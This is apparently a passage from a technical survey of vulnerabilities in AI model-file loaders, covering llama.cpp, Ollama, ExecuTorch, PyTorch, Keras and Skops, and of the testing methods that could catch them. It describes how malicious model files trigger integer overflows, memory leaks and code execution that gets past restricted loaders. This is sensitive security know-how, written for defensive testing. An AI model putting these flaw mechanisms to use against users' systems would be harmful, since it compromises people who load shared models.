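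NVD's *CVE-2025-53630* (July 2025) describes another integer overflow, this one in `gguf_init_from_file_impl`. It could lead to reads and writes outside a block on the heap, the memory that a program requests while it runs. The developers fixed it, but in March 2026 CVE-2026-27940 described one more overflow in the same function. The loader requested too little memory and then wrote at least 528 bytes from the file past the end of it. According to NVD, this flaw bypassed the 2025 fix, which had "overlooked some areas".

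The two records do not identify the calculations involved, but an invented example shows how a fix can miss part of a problem:

```c
if (padded > SIZE_MAX - total) return NULL;   // added by the first fix
total += padded;                              // size of all tensors so far
/* ... */
buffer = malloc(total + overhead);            // can still wrap around
```

Suppose the developers add a regression test, a unit test that checks that an old bug has not returned. Its file contains tensors whose sizes add up to more than 2<sup>64</sup> bytes. The loader rejects the file at the first line, so the test passes. Tensors that add up to 2<sup>64</sup> − 32 bytes get past that line, but the last line then adds an overhead of 400 bytes, and the total wraps around to 368. The regression test cannot reveal this second overflow because its file never reaches the last line.

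To cover the whole class of errors, a property test like the one for safetensors could generate sizes close to the limit and compare the memory the loader reserves with an exact calculation. Developers can also find every calculation that uses a number from the file and replace it with a function that reports overflow. Adding the regression file to the fuzzer's seed corpus may also help, since a mutated copy might get past the new check.

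### Tensor sizes and token lengths

CVE-2026-33298 concerns `ggml_nbytes`, the function that calculates how many bytes a tensor needs. As in the safetensors audit, the calculation could wrap around. GCVE's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) gives an example in which the function returns 4 MB for a tensor that needs exabytes. Code that later processed the tensor could write far outside the tensor's memory. The developers fixed this in build b7824, but the overflow in CVE-2026-27940 remained until b8146.

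CVE-2025-49847 has a different cause. When llama.cpp copies a token's text, it first checks that the text fits in the available space. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-49847* (2025), this check converted the token's length to a signed 32-bit number, which can't hold values of 2<sup>31</sup> or more. A length of 3,000,000,000 became −1,294,967,296, which is less than any amount of free space, so the check passed and the program copied all three billion bytes.

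A fuzzer is unlikely to find this flaw. The token must be at least 2 GiB long, so the file probably must be that large too, and fuzzers normally use much smaller inputs. Compiler warnings about implicit conversions would not help, because the programmer wrote the conversion explicitly. A reviewer checking for conversions of lengths to 32 bits could spot the flaw from a single line of code. By May 2026 the GGUF parser also limited each string to 1 GiB, which rules out a token of this length.

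### The May 2026 advisory and the maintainers' response

A post to the public mailing list oss-security on 15 May 2026 reported six more flaws in llama.cpp's GGUF parsers. Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026) credits Hermes Agent, an AI agent from Nous Research, with finding them during an automated code audit. It rates one flaw as critical, two as high and three as medium.

The advisory's critical rating looks wrong. A GGUF file can set its own alignment, and the advisory is correct that the parser does not limit its size. However, the claim that an alignment of 2<sup>31</sup> produces a faulty bit mask even on 64-bit systems is based on a 32-bit calculation. With 64 bits, the mask is correct, and the parser jumps to a position 2 GiB into the file. If the file is shorter, the next read returns no data and does not access memory out of bounds. The demonstration file also misstates the length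 of a field name, so the parser should reject it before using the alignment.

Details in the advisory itself weaken several of the other claims. According to the advisory, the parser compares string lengths with the remaining bytes, rejects unknown data types in most cases, and already checks for the zero that could cause a division error. The most convincing finding is that the separate Python GGUF reader doesn't limit the number of tensor dimensions, while the C++ parser rejects tensors with more than four. Differential testing would have exposed this difference with one file.

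The advisory gives the same date for discovery and publication and lists no contact with the maintainers. The Openwall posting has no reply from them, and there appears to be no public response elsewhere. In January 2026 they had already merged a proposal by ngxson (2026), in *security*, to "narrow down the scope of what we consider a vulnerability". This does not show that they would have rejected the six claims, and they fixed the four numbered flaws described above.

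In *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, Tokarev and Itach (2026) reported ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp. They could not complete the disclosure process with its maintainers, so they obtained CVE numbers through the security company VulnCheck. Five of the vulnerabilities were still unfixed on 1 June 2026, and the researchers published their own patches for those.

Two of the unfixed flaws were in llama-server, which serves a model over a network. The server can unload an idle model to save memory, but another thread may still be using the model's vocabulary. Tokarev and Itach found this use-after-free error by reading the code. They laid out the steps of two threads on a timeline and looked for a moment when one could free an object that the other still needed. A harness that loads one file at a time in a single thread cannot find such an error. The researchers do not explain how they found the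 flaws in GGUF handling.

### Ollama's memory leak

Ollama, another program for running models locally, had an out-of-bounds read, CVE-2026-7482, in versions before 0.17.1, according to The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026). The bug occurred even though Ollama is written mostly in Go, a language that normally stops a program when it reads beyond the end of an array. Cyera, the security company that reported the bug, estimates in *Bleeding Llama* (2026) that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet.

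The mistake was in the code for quantization, which converts a model's numbers to a different precision. Ollama multiplied a tensor's dimensions to get the number of elements, then passed that number and a pointer to the data to a conversion function written in C. It never checked that the file contained that much data. If the file contained less, the function read past the end of the data into whatever came next in memory. Ollama then saved the result as part of a new model, which an attacker could retrieve. The leaked memory could include other users' messages, as well as passwords or keys stored in environment variables.

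Go's protection did not apply because Ollama used the `unsafe` package, which allows direct access to memory. Cyera notes that Ollama used the package nowhere else. A reviewer could therefore have found the risky code with a text search, but would still have had to read it to notice the missing check.

*Bleeding Llama* (Suiche, 2026) includes an AI agent's analysis of a file that describes a tensor of 4,096 16-bit numbers, which need 8,192 bytes, but contains only 256 bytes of data. The converter reads the missing 7,936 bytes from elsewhere in memory. The agent also found that llama.cpp's C++ loader checks each read against the number of bytes left in the file, which Ollama's version did not do. Giving the same short file to both programs would have exposed the difference. The agent partly blames the leak on a new Go buffer that the program never fills, but Go sets new buffers to zero, so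 Cyera's explanation is more plausible.

AddressSanitizer might have missed the error in an ordinary fuzzing setup. Go probably allocated the buffer that the C function read, and a sanitizer that tracks only C's memory would have no record of where that buffer ends. A property test would avoid this problem by comparing the size implied by each tensor's shape with the amount of data in the file.

Cyera traces the faulty code in detail but does not say how its researchers found it. A second Ollama flaw, CVE-2026-5757, also leaks heap memory through quantization. Snoke, writing for the US vulnerability coordination centre CERT/CC, credits Jeremy Brown, who found it through "AI-assisted vulnerability research". CERT/CC notified Ollama on 9 February 2026, a week after Cyera did, and the two records may describe the same mistake.

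### The ExecuTorch CVEs

ExecuTorch loads models from PTE files, which contain instructions for running the model as well as its tensors. Meta published at least five CVEs for this runtime in 2025:

- CVE-2025-30404, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-335* (2026) covers, is an integer overflow during model loading.
- CVE-2025-30405 is another integer overflow. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-332* (2026), it can place objects outside the memory allocated for them.
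- CVE-2025-54949 is a heap buffer overflow. OSV's *CVE-2025-54949* (2025) shows that the fix also changed a unit test.
- CVE-2025-54950, the subject of OSV's *PYSEC-2026-334* (2026), is an out-of-bounds access during loading.
- CVE-2025-54951 is a group of buffer overflows. OSV's *CVE-2025-54951* (2025) shows that the fix changed `parseTensor`, the function that reads tensors.

None of these entries describes how the errors were found. The fixes did not remove the underlying weakness. In early 2026, auditors found that the code for reading tensors still relied on a size calculation that could overflow.

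### The 2026 audit of ExecuTorch

The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a non-profit, commissioned the ExecuTorch audit from Trail of Bits. Three consultants spent nine person-weeks on it between 12 January and 11 February 2026. In *PyTorch ExecuTorch Security Assessment*, Cygan, Vandevanter and Dahlgren (2026) reported 42 findings: eight of high severity, 14 medium, 19 low and one undetermined. They classified 32 as failures to validate data.

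The consultants concentrated on PTE parsing, model loading and memory safety in the C++ runtime, and did not try to read all the code. They examined only four of the backends, which pass work to particular processors or libraries, and did not focus on the Python tools that create PTE files. OSTIF says the project would benefit from a complete review of its components.

A language model drafted the fuzzing harness, its build settings and a dictionary of values for the fuzzer to insert. The consultants changed the harness several times during the audit. The harness loaded a PTE file, prepared inputs and tried to run the model, mostly under AddressSanitizer. The consultants reproduced and debugged each crash on a clean build of ExecuTorch to avoid reporting faults in the harness as findings.

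Cygan and colleagues credit 23 findings to libFuzzer, a coverage-guided fuzzer. ExecuTorch's existing fuzz tests had missed them. Nine concern the XNNPACK backend, which read part of the model file without first verifying its structure. Another came from a reversed comparison, which accepted buffers that were too small and rejected larger ones.

The fuzzer found more than half of the flaws but only two of the eight most serious. The other six were four integer overflows, a missing bounds check on an array index, and unsafe loading of pickle data in a developer tool. No fuzzer working on PTE files could have found the pickle flaw, because the tool reads a different kind of file.

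### Why the fuzzer missed the integer overflows

The audit includes nine findings about integer overflows, and Cygan and colleagues credit none of them to the fuzzer. The printed harness and build settings suggest why. Two of the overflows were in the CUDA and Vulkan backends, which use graphics processors, and the harness included neither. An overflow in the main tensor code was closer to the code the fuzzer ran, but triggering it required a very unusual file. The tensor's size had to wrap around to a value small enough to pass a later check, and the model then had to write to that tensor.

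The auditors demonstrated this overflow with a standard operation that fills a tensor with one value. The fuzzer probably could not have run that operation, because the harness's build file does not appear to include the library that contains it. The fuzzer's dictionary also contained no integer larger than 4,096. Mutation can produce larger numbers, but the dictionary did not supply the values most likely to cause an overflow.

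The sanitizer was another limitation because, as with the toy loader, AddressSanitizer could report only a bad memory access that followed the overflow. The auditors used UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer only occasionally and recommended running more sanitizers. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer's default checks also ignore unsigned wraparound, so developers have to turn on a separate check to detect it.

Searching the source code worked better for this class of error. Semgrep, a tool that finds patterns in code, reported nothing with its existing rules. The auditors then wrote rules for mistakes they had already seen, such as a bounds check of the form `offset + size <= limit`, in which the addition can wrap around as it did in the toy loader. Cygan and colleagues credit these rules with three of the nine overflow findings. They name no tool for the other six, which they probably found by reading the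 code.

The custom rules found 26 more variants of known problems. Searching this way helps avoid an incomplete fix because it checks every matching line, including lines that no test file reaches. It misses calculations written in forms the rules do not cover.

### The fix review

Trail of Bits checked the fixes from 27 to 29 April 2026. It judged 37 of the 42 findings resolved, three partly resolved and two unresolved:

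| Finding | Severity | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model can overwrite data inside the loaded file and corrupt memory | High | Open-source builds block the old feature responsible, but Meta's internal builds still allow it |
| A file can request unlimited memory | Low | The loader rejects negative sizes but sets no upper limit |
| Compiler warnings about number conversions | Undetermined | Developers have fixed some of them |
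| A file can cause an endless loop in XNNPACK | Low | The developers left the problem to XNNPACK, a separate project |
| XNNPACK tensors can have too many dimensions | Low | The developers have not agreed on a limit |

Some of the fixes address more than one line of code. ExecuTorch now checks each program at load time and rejects tensors whose sizes would overflow. This protects later code that uses the same calculation, as long as every file goes through the check. The developers also expanded their fuzz tests. After fixing the missing bounds check on an array index, they added a similar check to another instruction.

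The fix review covered only the reported problems. In the original audit, Cygan and colleagues wrote that they were convinced more high-severity flaws remained. They advised developers not to load models from untrusted sources until ExecuTorch's validation had improved significantly.

### Discovery methods and missing oracles

This table lists the main flaws and an oracle that could have caught each one, given a suitable input. "Exact size check" means recalculating the size without overflow and comparing it with the loader's result or with the data in the file.

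| Flaw | Cause | Discovery method | Suitable oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-49847, llama.cpp | Conversion to 32 bits makes a huge length negative | Not stated | Sanitizer |
| CVE-2025-53630, llama.cpp | Integer overflow in the GGUF parser | Not stated | Exact size check |
| CVE-2026-27940, llama.cpp | Another overflow in the same function | Not stated | Exact size check |
| CVE-2026-33298, llama.cpp | Tensor size wraps around | Not stated | Exact size check |
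| Python GGUF reader, May 2026 advisory | No limit on dimensions | AI agent | Disagreement with the C++ parser |
| CVE-2026-43631 and CVE-2026-43632, llama-server | One thread releases a model that another is using | Manual reading | Sanitizer, with overlapping requests |
| CVE-2026-7482, Ollama | Converter trusts the stated shape | Not stated | Exact size check |
| CVE-2026-5757, Ollama | Memory leak during quantization | AI-assisted research | Exact size check, if the cause is the same |
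| Five CVEs from 2025, ExecuTorch | Integer overflows and out-of-bounds accesses | Not stated | Exact size check or sanitizer |
| Nine overflows in the ExecuTorch audit | Unchecked arithmetic | Custom search rules for three; not stated for six | Exact size check |
| Reversed comparison in the ExecuTorch audit | Loader accepts buffers that are too small | Fuzzing | Sanitizer |

A sanitizer could also catch most of the overflows if a test file led to a bad memory access.

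### Biases in vulnerability records

The table cannot show which test method works best, because the discovery method is unknown for 10 of the 11 CVEs that concern loading or converting models. The discovery field in CVE Program's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) is "UNKNOWN". Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29152* (2025) names Yuuoniy as the reporter of that flaw but does not give the method. CVE Program's *CVE-2026-5757* (2026) also lists the discovery as unknown, even though Brown found that Ollama flaw with AI.

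CVE records leave out many of the bugs that routine testing catches, because when a unit test or fuzzer finds a bug before release, developers can fix it without requesting a CVE. The records also do not show how much testing a project did, so a loader with no CVEs may be well tested or may never have attracted a researcher's attention.

The number of CVEs is also an unreliable count of mistakes. CVE-2025-54951 covers several buffer overflows, while the two Ollama records may cover only one flaw. The ExecuTorch audit lists its 42 findings under Trail of Bits' own numbers, so a search for CVEs could miss most of them. Whether a bug gets a CVE also depends on the people involved. Maintainers can decide a bug is outside their security policy, and a researcher can then ask another organisation for a CVE, as Tokarev and Itach did.

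Publication dates can be misleading too, so counting records by year would give a poor picture of when developers introduced or fixed bugs. Cyera reported the Ollama flaw on 2 February 2026, and Ollama shared a proposed fix on 25 February, but the CVE did not appear until 1 May. CVE-2026-33298 appeared 12 days after CVE-2026-27940, although llama.cpp had fixed it in an earlier build. OSV's *CVE-2026-52131* (2026), published in September 2026, describes a flaw in builds up to b5693, a build that probably dates from June 2025.

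Severity scores vary even for similar flaws. CVE-2026-33298, CVE-2025-49847 and CVE-2025-54951 all let a malicious model file corrupt memory and possibly run code, and all three have the highest ratings for potential damage. Their overall scores differ because they are scored as different types of attack. CVE-2026-33298 is scored 7.8, as a local attack that requires some action by the victim. CVE-2025-49847 is scored 8.8, as a network attack that also requires the victim to act, and CVE-2025-54951 is scored 9.8, as a network attack that requires no action by the victim.

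## Code execution in loaders that are meant to be safe

Restricted loaders limit what a model file can call, usually with an allowlist. They defend against files that call harmful functions, rather than files that corrupt memory. PyTorch, Keras and Skops (a library for saving scikit-learn models) all offer restricted loading, and researchers have run code despite the restrictions in all three.

### How the restrictions work

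PyTorch's `torch.load` reads pickle files. With `weights_only=True`, it uses a separate unpickler that checks every requested function or class against an allowlist and stops if the name is missing. The PyTorch change *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load` (#86812)* allowed basic Python types such as numbers, strings, lists and dictionaries, along with tensors and the objects that hold their data. The unpickler also supports only part of the pickle language. Debian's *_weights_only_unpickler.py* imports 34 of pickle's 68 opcodes.

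PyTorch added the `weights_only` option in version 1.13 and made it the default in version 2.6. Users can extend its allowlist with the `safe_globals` setting. As mikaylagawarecki explains in *BC-Breaking Change*, a checkpoint that contains NumPy arrays or other extra objects needs this setting, and the error message from a failed load should show the user what to add. This is convenient for a trusted file, but a hurried user loading a stranger's file may approve one name after another until the model loads, which lets an attacker choose what goes on the allowlist.

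Keras and Skops store a model's structure as JSON inside a ZIP archive. Keras's safe mode is on by default and originally blocked only Lambda layers, which can contain compiled Python code. Skops lists any types in a file that it does not trust by default, and the user must approve them before the file will load. JSON contains no instructions, but both libraries turn names in the JSON into Python functions and objects. Their safety therefore depends on the checks they make during that step, much as with pickle.

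### Why a fuzzer records a breach as a normal run

As with ordinary pickle files, a forbidden call in a restricted loader doesn't necessarily cause a crash or a sanitizer report. Exceptions don't reveal it either, because the loader should raise one whenever it refuses a file. The fuzzer can't distinguish a correct refusal from an exception raised just after the forbidden call, when the attack has already succeeded.

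### Six flaws in Keras and Skops

Digregorio and colleagues looked for such breaches by manually reading the latest source code of Keras and Skops, concentrating on the parts that enforce the restrictions. They found six flaws that each let a model file run arbitrary code during loading. Before their work, no CVE concerned safe mode or the `.keras` format, and only one concerned Skops, evidently because few people had looked for such flaws.

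| Flaw | What the loader failed to check | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-1550, Keras | Whether a "layer" named in the file was really a layer or some unrelated Python function | Keras 3.9 imports only from a small set of trusted modules |
| CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9906, Keras | Whether a function inside a trusted module was safe to call | Keras accepts only objects designed for saving in models, and blocks several internal functions |
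| CVE-2025-9905, Keras | Lambda layers in the older HDF5 format, where Keras silently ignored safe mode | Keras 3.11.3 applies safe mode to HDF5 files |
| CVE-2025-54413, Skops | Which attribute of an approved object the file requested | Skops 0.12.0 checks the object's real type and shows the attribute to the user |
| CVE-2025-54412, Skops | The name it actually used, which could differ from the name it had checked | Skops 0.12.0 requires the names to agree |
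| CVE-2025-54886, Skops | Files that were not ZIP archives, which one function passed to an unrestricted pickle-based loader | Skops 0.13.0 asks for explicit permission first |

The HDF5 flaw and the last Skops flaw have the same cause. Each library had a restricted loader and an older, unrestricted one, and a file in the older format reached the unrestricted loader without warning. Unit tests of the restricted loader would all have passed.

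CVE-2025-54413 and CVE-2025-54412 arose because Skops showed the user a description of the file and then acted on fields that the description left out. A property test could find this kind of flaw by generating JSON descriptions with many combinations of names, replacing the real objects with harmless stand-ins, and recording everything the loader looks up. The test would fail if the loader used an object that the user had no chance to approve.

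Google's security team first declined to act on the HDF5 report because it considered a fix infeasible. It told the researchers that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary", but added that the Keras developers might disagree. The developers did disagree, and extended safe mode to the old format. Such fixes protect only users who install them, and Digregorio and colleagues found that after the first fix came out, Keras 2 releases from 2023 were still getting far more downloads than most Keras 3 releases.

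### What users read into the word "safe"

The same study surveyed 62 people, 53 of whom had loaded or shared models. Those 53 saw four short scripts, rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be running each one, and explained any discomfort.

| Script | Average comfort | Worried about code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode=False` | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, `safe_mode=True` | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
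| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

Participants had some reason to feel more comfortable, because both settings block the simplest attacks. How little they still worried is harder to justify. Only four of the 44 participants whose main field was not cybersecurity still saw a risk of code execution with safe mode on.

The names of the settings may also affect how people judge the risk. Both unrestricted modes allow a file to run any code, yet far more people worried about the Keras script, whose text contains the words "safe mode" and "false". The survey can't isolate this effect because the scripts also differed in other ways. For example, participants learned that PyTorch's restricted mode would require them to get the model's code separately, which carries its own risk. The researchers also recruited only a small sample,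 through social media and direct contact.

Hugging Face's scan results had a similar influence, with 39 of the 53 saying that a site with built-in scanners would make them more comfortable. To see whether that comfort was justified, the researchers uploaded a working example of each flaw to the site, with Hugging Face's permission, several weeks after the CVEs became public. The site labelled three of the six files "Unsafe" and the two that attacked Skops's own format "Safe". The remaining file got no label because one scan never finished. None of the scanners supported the Skops format, so "Safe" meant only that they had found nothing in files they could not interpret. The site also labelled harmless models "Unsafe" if they contained a Lambda layer that did nothing.

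### Two different failures in PyTorch

PyTorch's restricted mode has had two serious CVEs that call for quite different tests. One of them, CVE-2025-32434, allowed a file to run commands in versions up to 2.5.1, according to OSV's *PyTorch* (2025). The original report, included there, says the official documentation described this mode as safe.

Zhou and Song (2025) describe in *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* how they found the flaw. They noticed, without a crash to prompt them, that `torch.load` still accepted TorchScript files in restricted mode. TorchScript files store a model's program as well as its weights, and PyTorch runs that program in a separate engine. The researchers then studied the engine until they found a way to execute code.

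A comment by Alexander Lent on a Fedora bug report, Hanwate's *CVE-2025-32434 python-torch* (2025), gives a slightly different account of the fix. Lent attributes the flaw to an old tar-based format, which PyTorch could load only unsafely but still loaded in restricted mode. On either account, the allowlist itself worked, but `torch.load` let some files bypass it, as Keras did with HDF5. PyTorch 2.6.0 fixed the flaw.

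CVE-2026-24747 is a flaw in PyTorch's restricted unpickler. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) lists two missing checks. The unpickler ran SETITEM and SETITEMS, the opcodes that add entries to a dictionary, without checking that their target was a dictionary. It also did not compare the number of elements a file declared for a tensor's storage with the data in the archive. Both mistakes can corrupt memory, which might let an attacker run code. Version 2.10.0 fixed them, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail* (2026). The NVD entry classifies the flaw as code injection and unsafe deserialization, so a search of the records for memory errors could miss it.

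The advisory also credits Zhou with this discovery but doesn't describe the method, and the links in the CVE record don't make it clear. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-24747* lists a PyTorch issue and a broken link containing a code change's number. PyTorch's release notes describe that change as a fix to how a learning-rate scheduler saves its state, which has no obvious connection with memory corruption.

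A security company reported what may be the same storage flaw. *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, 2026) describes a file whose metadata declares a large tensor but whose data is tiny. Cherny found the mismatch on 22 December 2025 and reported it the next day. PyTorch's security team closed the report as out of scope on 29 January 2026, two days after NVD published the CVE. Cherny does not say how the mismatch was found either.

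Whatever the method was, a format-aware fuzzer could have found both missing checks:

1. It starts from a small valid checkpoint, which is a ZIP archive containing a pickle and the raw data for each tensor.
2. It changes a declared size without changing the data, or changes which objects the opcodes act on.
3. It rebuilds the archive, so that the damage does not stop the loader at the ZIP stage.
4. It loads the file in a PyTorch build with AddressSanitizer and then reads every element of every tensor.

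A test needs to read the tensor's elements because a false size may cause no bad access until a program uses the tensor, as in the safetensors audit. An exact size check would catch the storage mismatch even without a sanitizer. Neither reading the elements nor checking the size would reveal CVE-2025-32434, in which PyTorch loaded and ran a well-formed program.

Restricted loading modes exist mainly to protect against untrusted files, but some developers consider these flaws a minor concern. One user, who could not upgrade from PyTorch 2.1.2, asked on the project's forum how to add the fix for CVE-2025-32434. A reply in *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2* said that the flaw matters only to people who load untrusted models, which they should not do anyway. That is sound advice for a team that loads only its own checkpoints.

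### A harmless file that the loader must refuse

The most direct test for a breach is a file that asks for a function outside the allowlist. The function can be harmless, such as one in the test code that only records that it ran:

```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("fmt", FORMATS)
@pytest.mark.parametrize("load", LOAD_FUNCTIONS)
def test_refuses_unlisted_function(fmt, load):
    marker.ran = False
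    file = make_file(fmt, function=marker)
    with pytest.raises(Exception):
        load(file, restricted=True)
    assert not marker.ran
```

The last line matters because a loader may call the function before raising an exception. The test also needs a control that checks that the same file loads and runs the marker when the restriction is off. Otherwise the test could pass because of a damaged file that no loader would accept.

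`FORMATS` should contain every format the library can read, including those it keeps for old files. `LOAD_FUNCTIONS` should contain every function that loads a model, directly or indirectly. With complete lists, this test would have exposed the HDF5 flaw in Keras and the pickle fallback in Skops. TorchScript needs a variant of the test because its programs use their own operators and can't call an arbitrary Python function. If restricted mode should reject the whole format, the variant can use any valid TorchScript file.

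### Watching for side effects

A marker file covers only the routes that somebody thought of. To detect a breach in a generated file, the test has to watch what the loader does. Python supports this with audit hooks, functions that it calls whenever the program is about to perform certain sensitive operations, such as opening a file, starting a process or connecting to a network. A test can install a hook that treats any of these as a failure:

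```python
active, seen = False, []

def watch(event, args):
    if active and event.startswith(("open", "os.", "subprocess.", "socket.")):
        seen.append(event)
        raise RuntimeError(event)

sys.addaudithook(watch)

@given(model_files())
def test_no_side_effects(data):
    global active
    seen.clear()
    active = True
    try:
        load(io.BytesIO(data))
    except Exception:
        pass
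    finally:
        active = False
    assert not seen
```

The exception in `watch` stops the operation before it happens. The test also keeps a list of events, because the loader might catch the exception and carry on. Python offers no way to remove a hook, so the test needs the `active` switch. The test passes the model from memory, since opening a model file would count as a failure. It should also load one ordinary model before it starts watching, because frameworks often import modules the first time they need them, which opens files.

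This lets a fuzzer detect a breach, but the hook fires only on operations that go through Python. TorchScript's engine is written in C++, and C++ code can open a file without triggering a Python event, so the hook could easily have missed an attack through CVE-2025-32434.

Monitoring at the operating-system level closes that gap. Conference Intel's *Advanced Bypass Techniques and a Novel Detection Approach* describes a proposal by Itay Ravia of Aim Security to load models in a sandbox and record their system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. Every file access, new process or network connection requires a system call, whichever language the code is in. Ordinary loading also makes many system calls, which the tester has to filter out, for instance by first recording the calls made while loading a set of harmless models.

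A model file can do harm without any suspicious operation during loading. In a demonstration of CVE-2025-9906, a model file used one of Keras's own functions to switch off safe mode. Neither an audit hook nor a system call log would show this change, because it only alters a setting in memory. A test can catch it by comparing the library's security settings before and after each load. Code in a model may also run only when someone uses the model, so the test should run the loaded model once before monitoring ends.

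### Checking every load call in a pipeline

A restricted mode, however well tested, does not protect a program that doesn't use it. The tool TorchFix finds calls to `torch.load` that leave `weights_only` unset, as mikaylagawarecki notes. These calls are risky in PyTorch versions before 2.6, where loading was unrestricted by default. Calls that set the option to `False` need a separate search.

Searching a project's own code also misses calls inside the libraries it uses. The text-processing library flair turns off restricted loading inside its loading function, because its models need functions that PyTorch's allowlist omits. A user who calls that function never sees the setting. Cherny found a similar problem in NVIDIA NeMo, a framework for building language models. Several of its importers set `trust_remote_code` to `True`, so importing a model from Hugging Face ran any Python code in the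 repository without asking the user. NVIDIA assigned this flaw CVE-2025-33236.

Run-time checks also cover code inside libraries. The original `weights_only` change added an environment variable, `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD`, that forces restricted loading for every `torch.load` call in the program. If a team runs its full test suite with this variable set, every step that depends on unrestricted `torch.load` calls fails visibly. The variable does not affect joblib, NumPy files or direct uses of pickle.

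An audit hook can detect when Python's ordinary unpickler looks up a class or function by listening for the `pickle.find_class` event. PyTorch's restricted unpickler doesn't raise this event because it does its own lookups. A pipeline test can therefore load one sample of every kind of file the pipeline accepts and report each event. Some reports will be harmless, because Python programs also use pickle to pass data between their own processes.

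### Allowlists tailored to each library

flair's decision shows how a strict allowlist can backfire. Kellas and colleagues measured how often PyTorch's default list gets in the way. They traced the pickle files in 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle, and 219 of these (15.4%) contained at least one model that restricted mode would refuse. The refused models used 36 functions and classes missing from the list, many of them from major libraries such as NumPy and Transformers. The 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

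One of flair's models had more than a million downloads. Hugging Face's pickle scanner flagged some of the model's imports. The researchers had to review the model and flair's source code by hand to establish that it was harmless, which few users would do for each download.

Kellas and colleagues' loader, PickleBall, automates part of this review. It derives a separate allowlist for each library by analysing the library's source code without running it. Starting from the class of model that the library saves, it collects the types of that class's attributes, then the types of their attributes, and so on. Then it finds the functions that pickle needs to restore objects of all these types.

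In the PickleBall paper's small example, a `Model` class has one attribute, a tensor that reads its weights from another file. The allowlist for this example would contain `Model`, the tensor class and the function that reads the weights. When a user loads a model, PickleBall replaces Python's pickle module and blocks anything not on the allowlist. This made loading about 2.6% slower.

In tests, PickleBall loaded 201 (79.8%) of 252 harmless models from Hugging Face and blocked all 84 malicious ones, some real and some made for research. PyTorch's restricted mode loaded 22% fewer harmless models, which means it loaded about 62% of them, or about 58% if the figure is in percentage points. The scanners in the comparison, which rely on fixed denylists, missed some known malicious models.

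The 79.8% loading rate probably doesn't apply to all pickle models, because the test set seems to contain an unusual number of difficult ones. PyTorch's mode refused roughly 40% of the harmless models in this test but caused problems in only 15% of the popular repositories. PickleBall still refused 51 harmless models, and users who return to ordinary pickle because of such refusals lose the protection, as flair's users did.

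PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious files, but by the 3/*n* rule this would still be compatible with a miss rate of up to 3.6% among similar files. The real samples were made before PickleBall existed, so their makers had no reason to work around it, but future attackers could write files that do.

### Allowed functions that are dangerous

PickleBall builds its allowlist from the functions that a library's models need, but a needed function can still be harmful when called with the wrong arguments. In the paper's example, the function that reads the weights takes a file name from the model file and opens the file with that name. Harmless models depend on this function, so it belongs on the allowlist, but an attacker could supply the name of a file that the loader should not read. Kellas and colleagues accept this limit. PickleBall stops a model file from calling arbitrary functions, but attackers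 can still combine the permitted ones, a technique called code reuse.

Code reuse has already bypassed one allowlist. Keras's fix for CVE-2025-1550 restricted imports to trusted modules, mostly its own. Digregorio and colleagues then ran code using only functions from those modules, which led to CVE-2025-9906. Keras responded by limiting the types of object a file could use and by blocking particular functions. The second measure is a denylist, so it may be incomplete.

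TorchScript had the same weakness on a larger scale. Its engine has more than 2,000 built-in operators, and Zhou and Song found two that let a model file access other files on the machine, according to Conference Intel's *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch*. Operators that are useful in a program run by its own author become dangerous when a stranger's model can use them.

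Calling functions in a sandbox can reveal gaps in a denylist and dangerous entries on an allowlist, but combinations of functions are much harder to cover. An allowlist of 50 functions permits 2,500 ordered pairs and 125,000 sequences of three, without counting different arguments. Short allowlists are safer because they contain fewer dangerous functions and far fewer combinations.

Google's security team was more pessimistic, telling Digregorio and colleagues that a truly safe mode "isn't really possible" in Python because "models are code". This argument is persuasive for formats that try to restore any Python object, but less so for formats that give up some of this flexibility. XGBoost, a library for decision-tree models, can save them as JSON without executable code because every model has the same basic structure. ONNX, a format shared by several frameworks, limits a model to a fixed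 set of mathematical operators. However, many scikit-learn models have no ONNX version, and the scikit-learn developers recommend the format only for running models, not for training them further. PyTorch's restricted mode also protects best when a file contains only tensors, but the user then has to get the code that defines the model from somewhere else, and that code can be malicious too.
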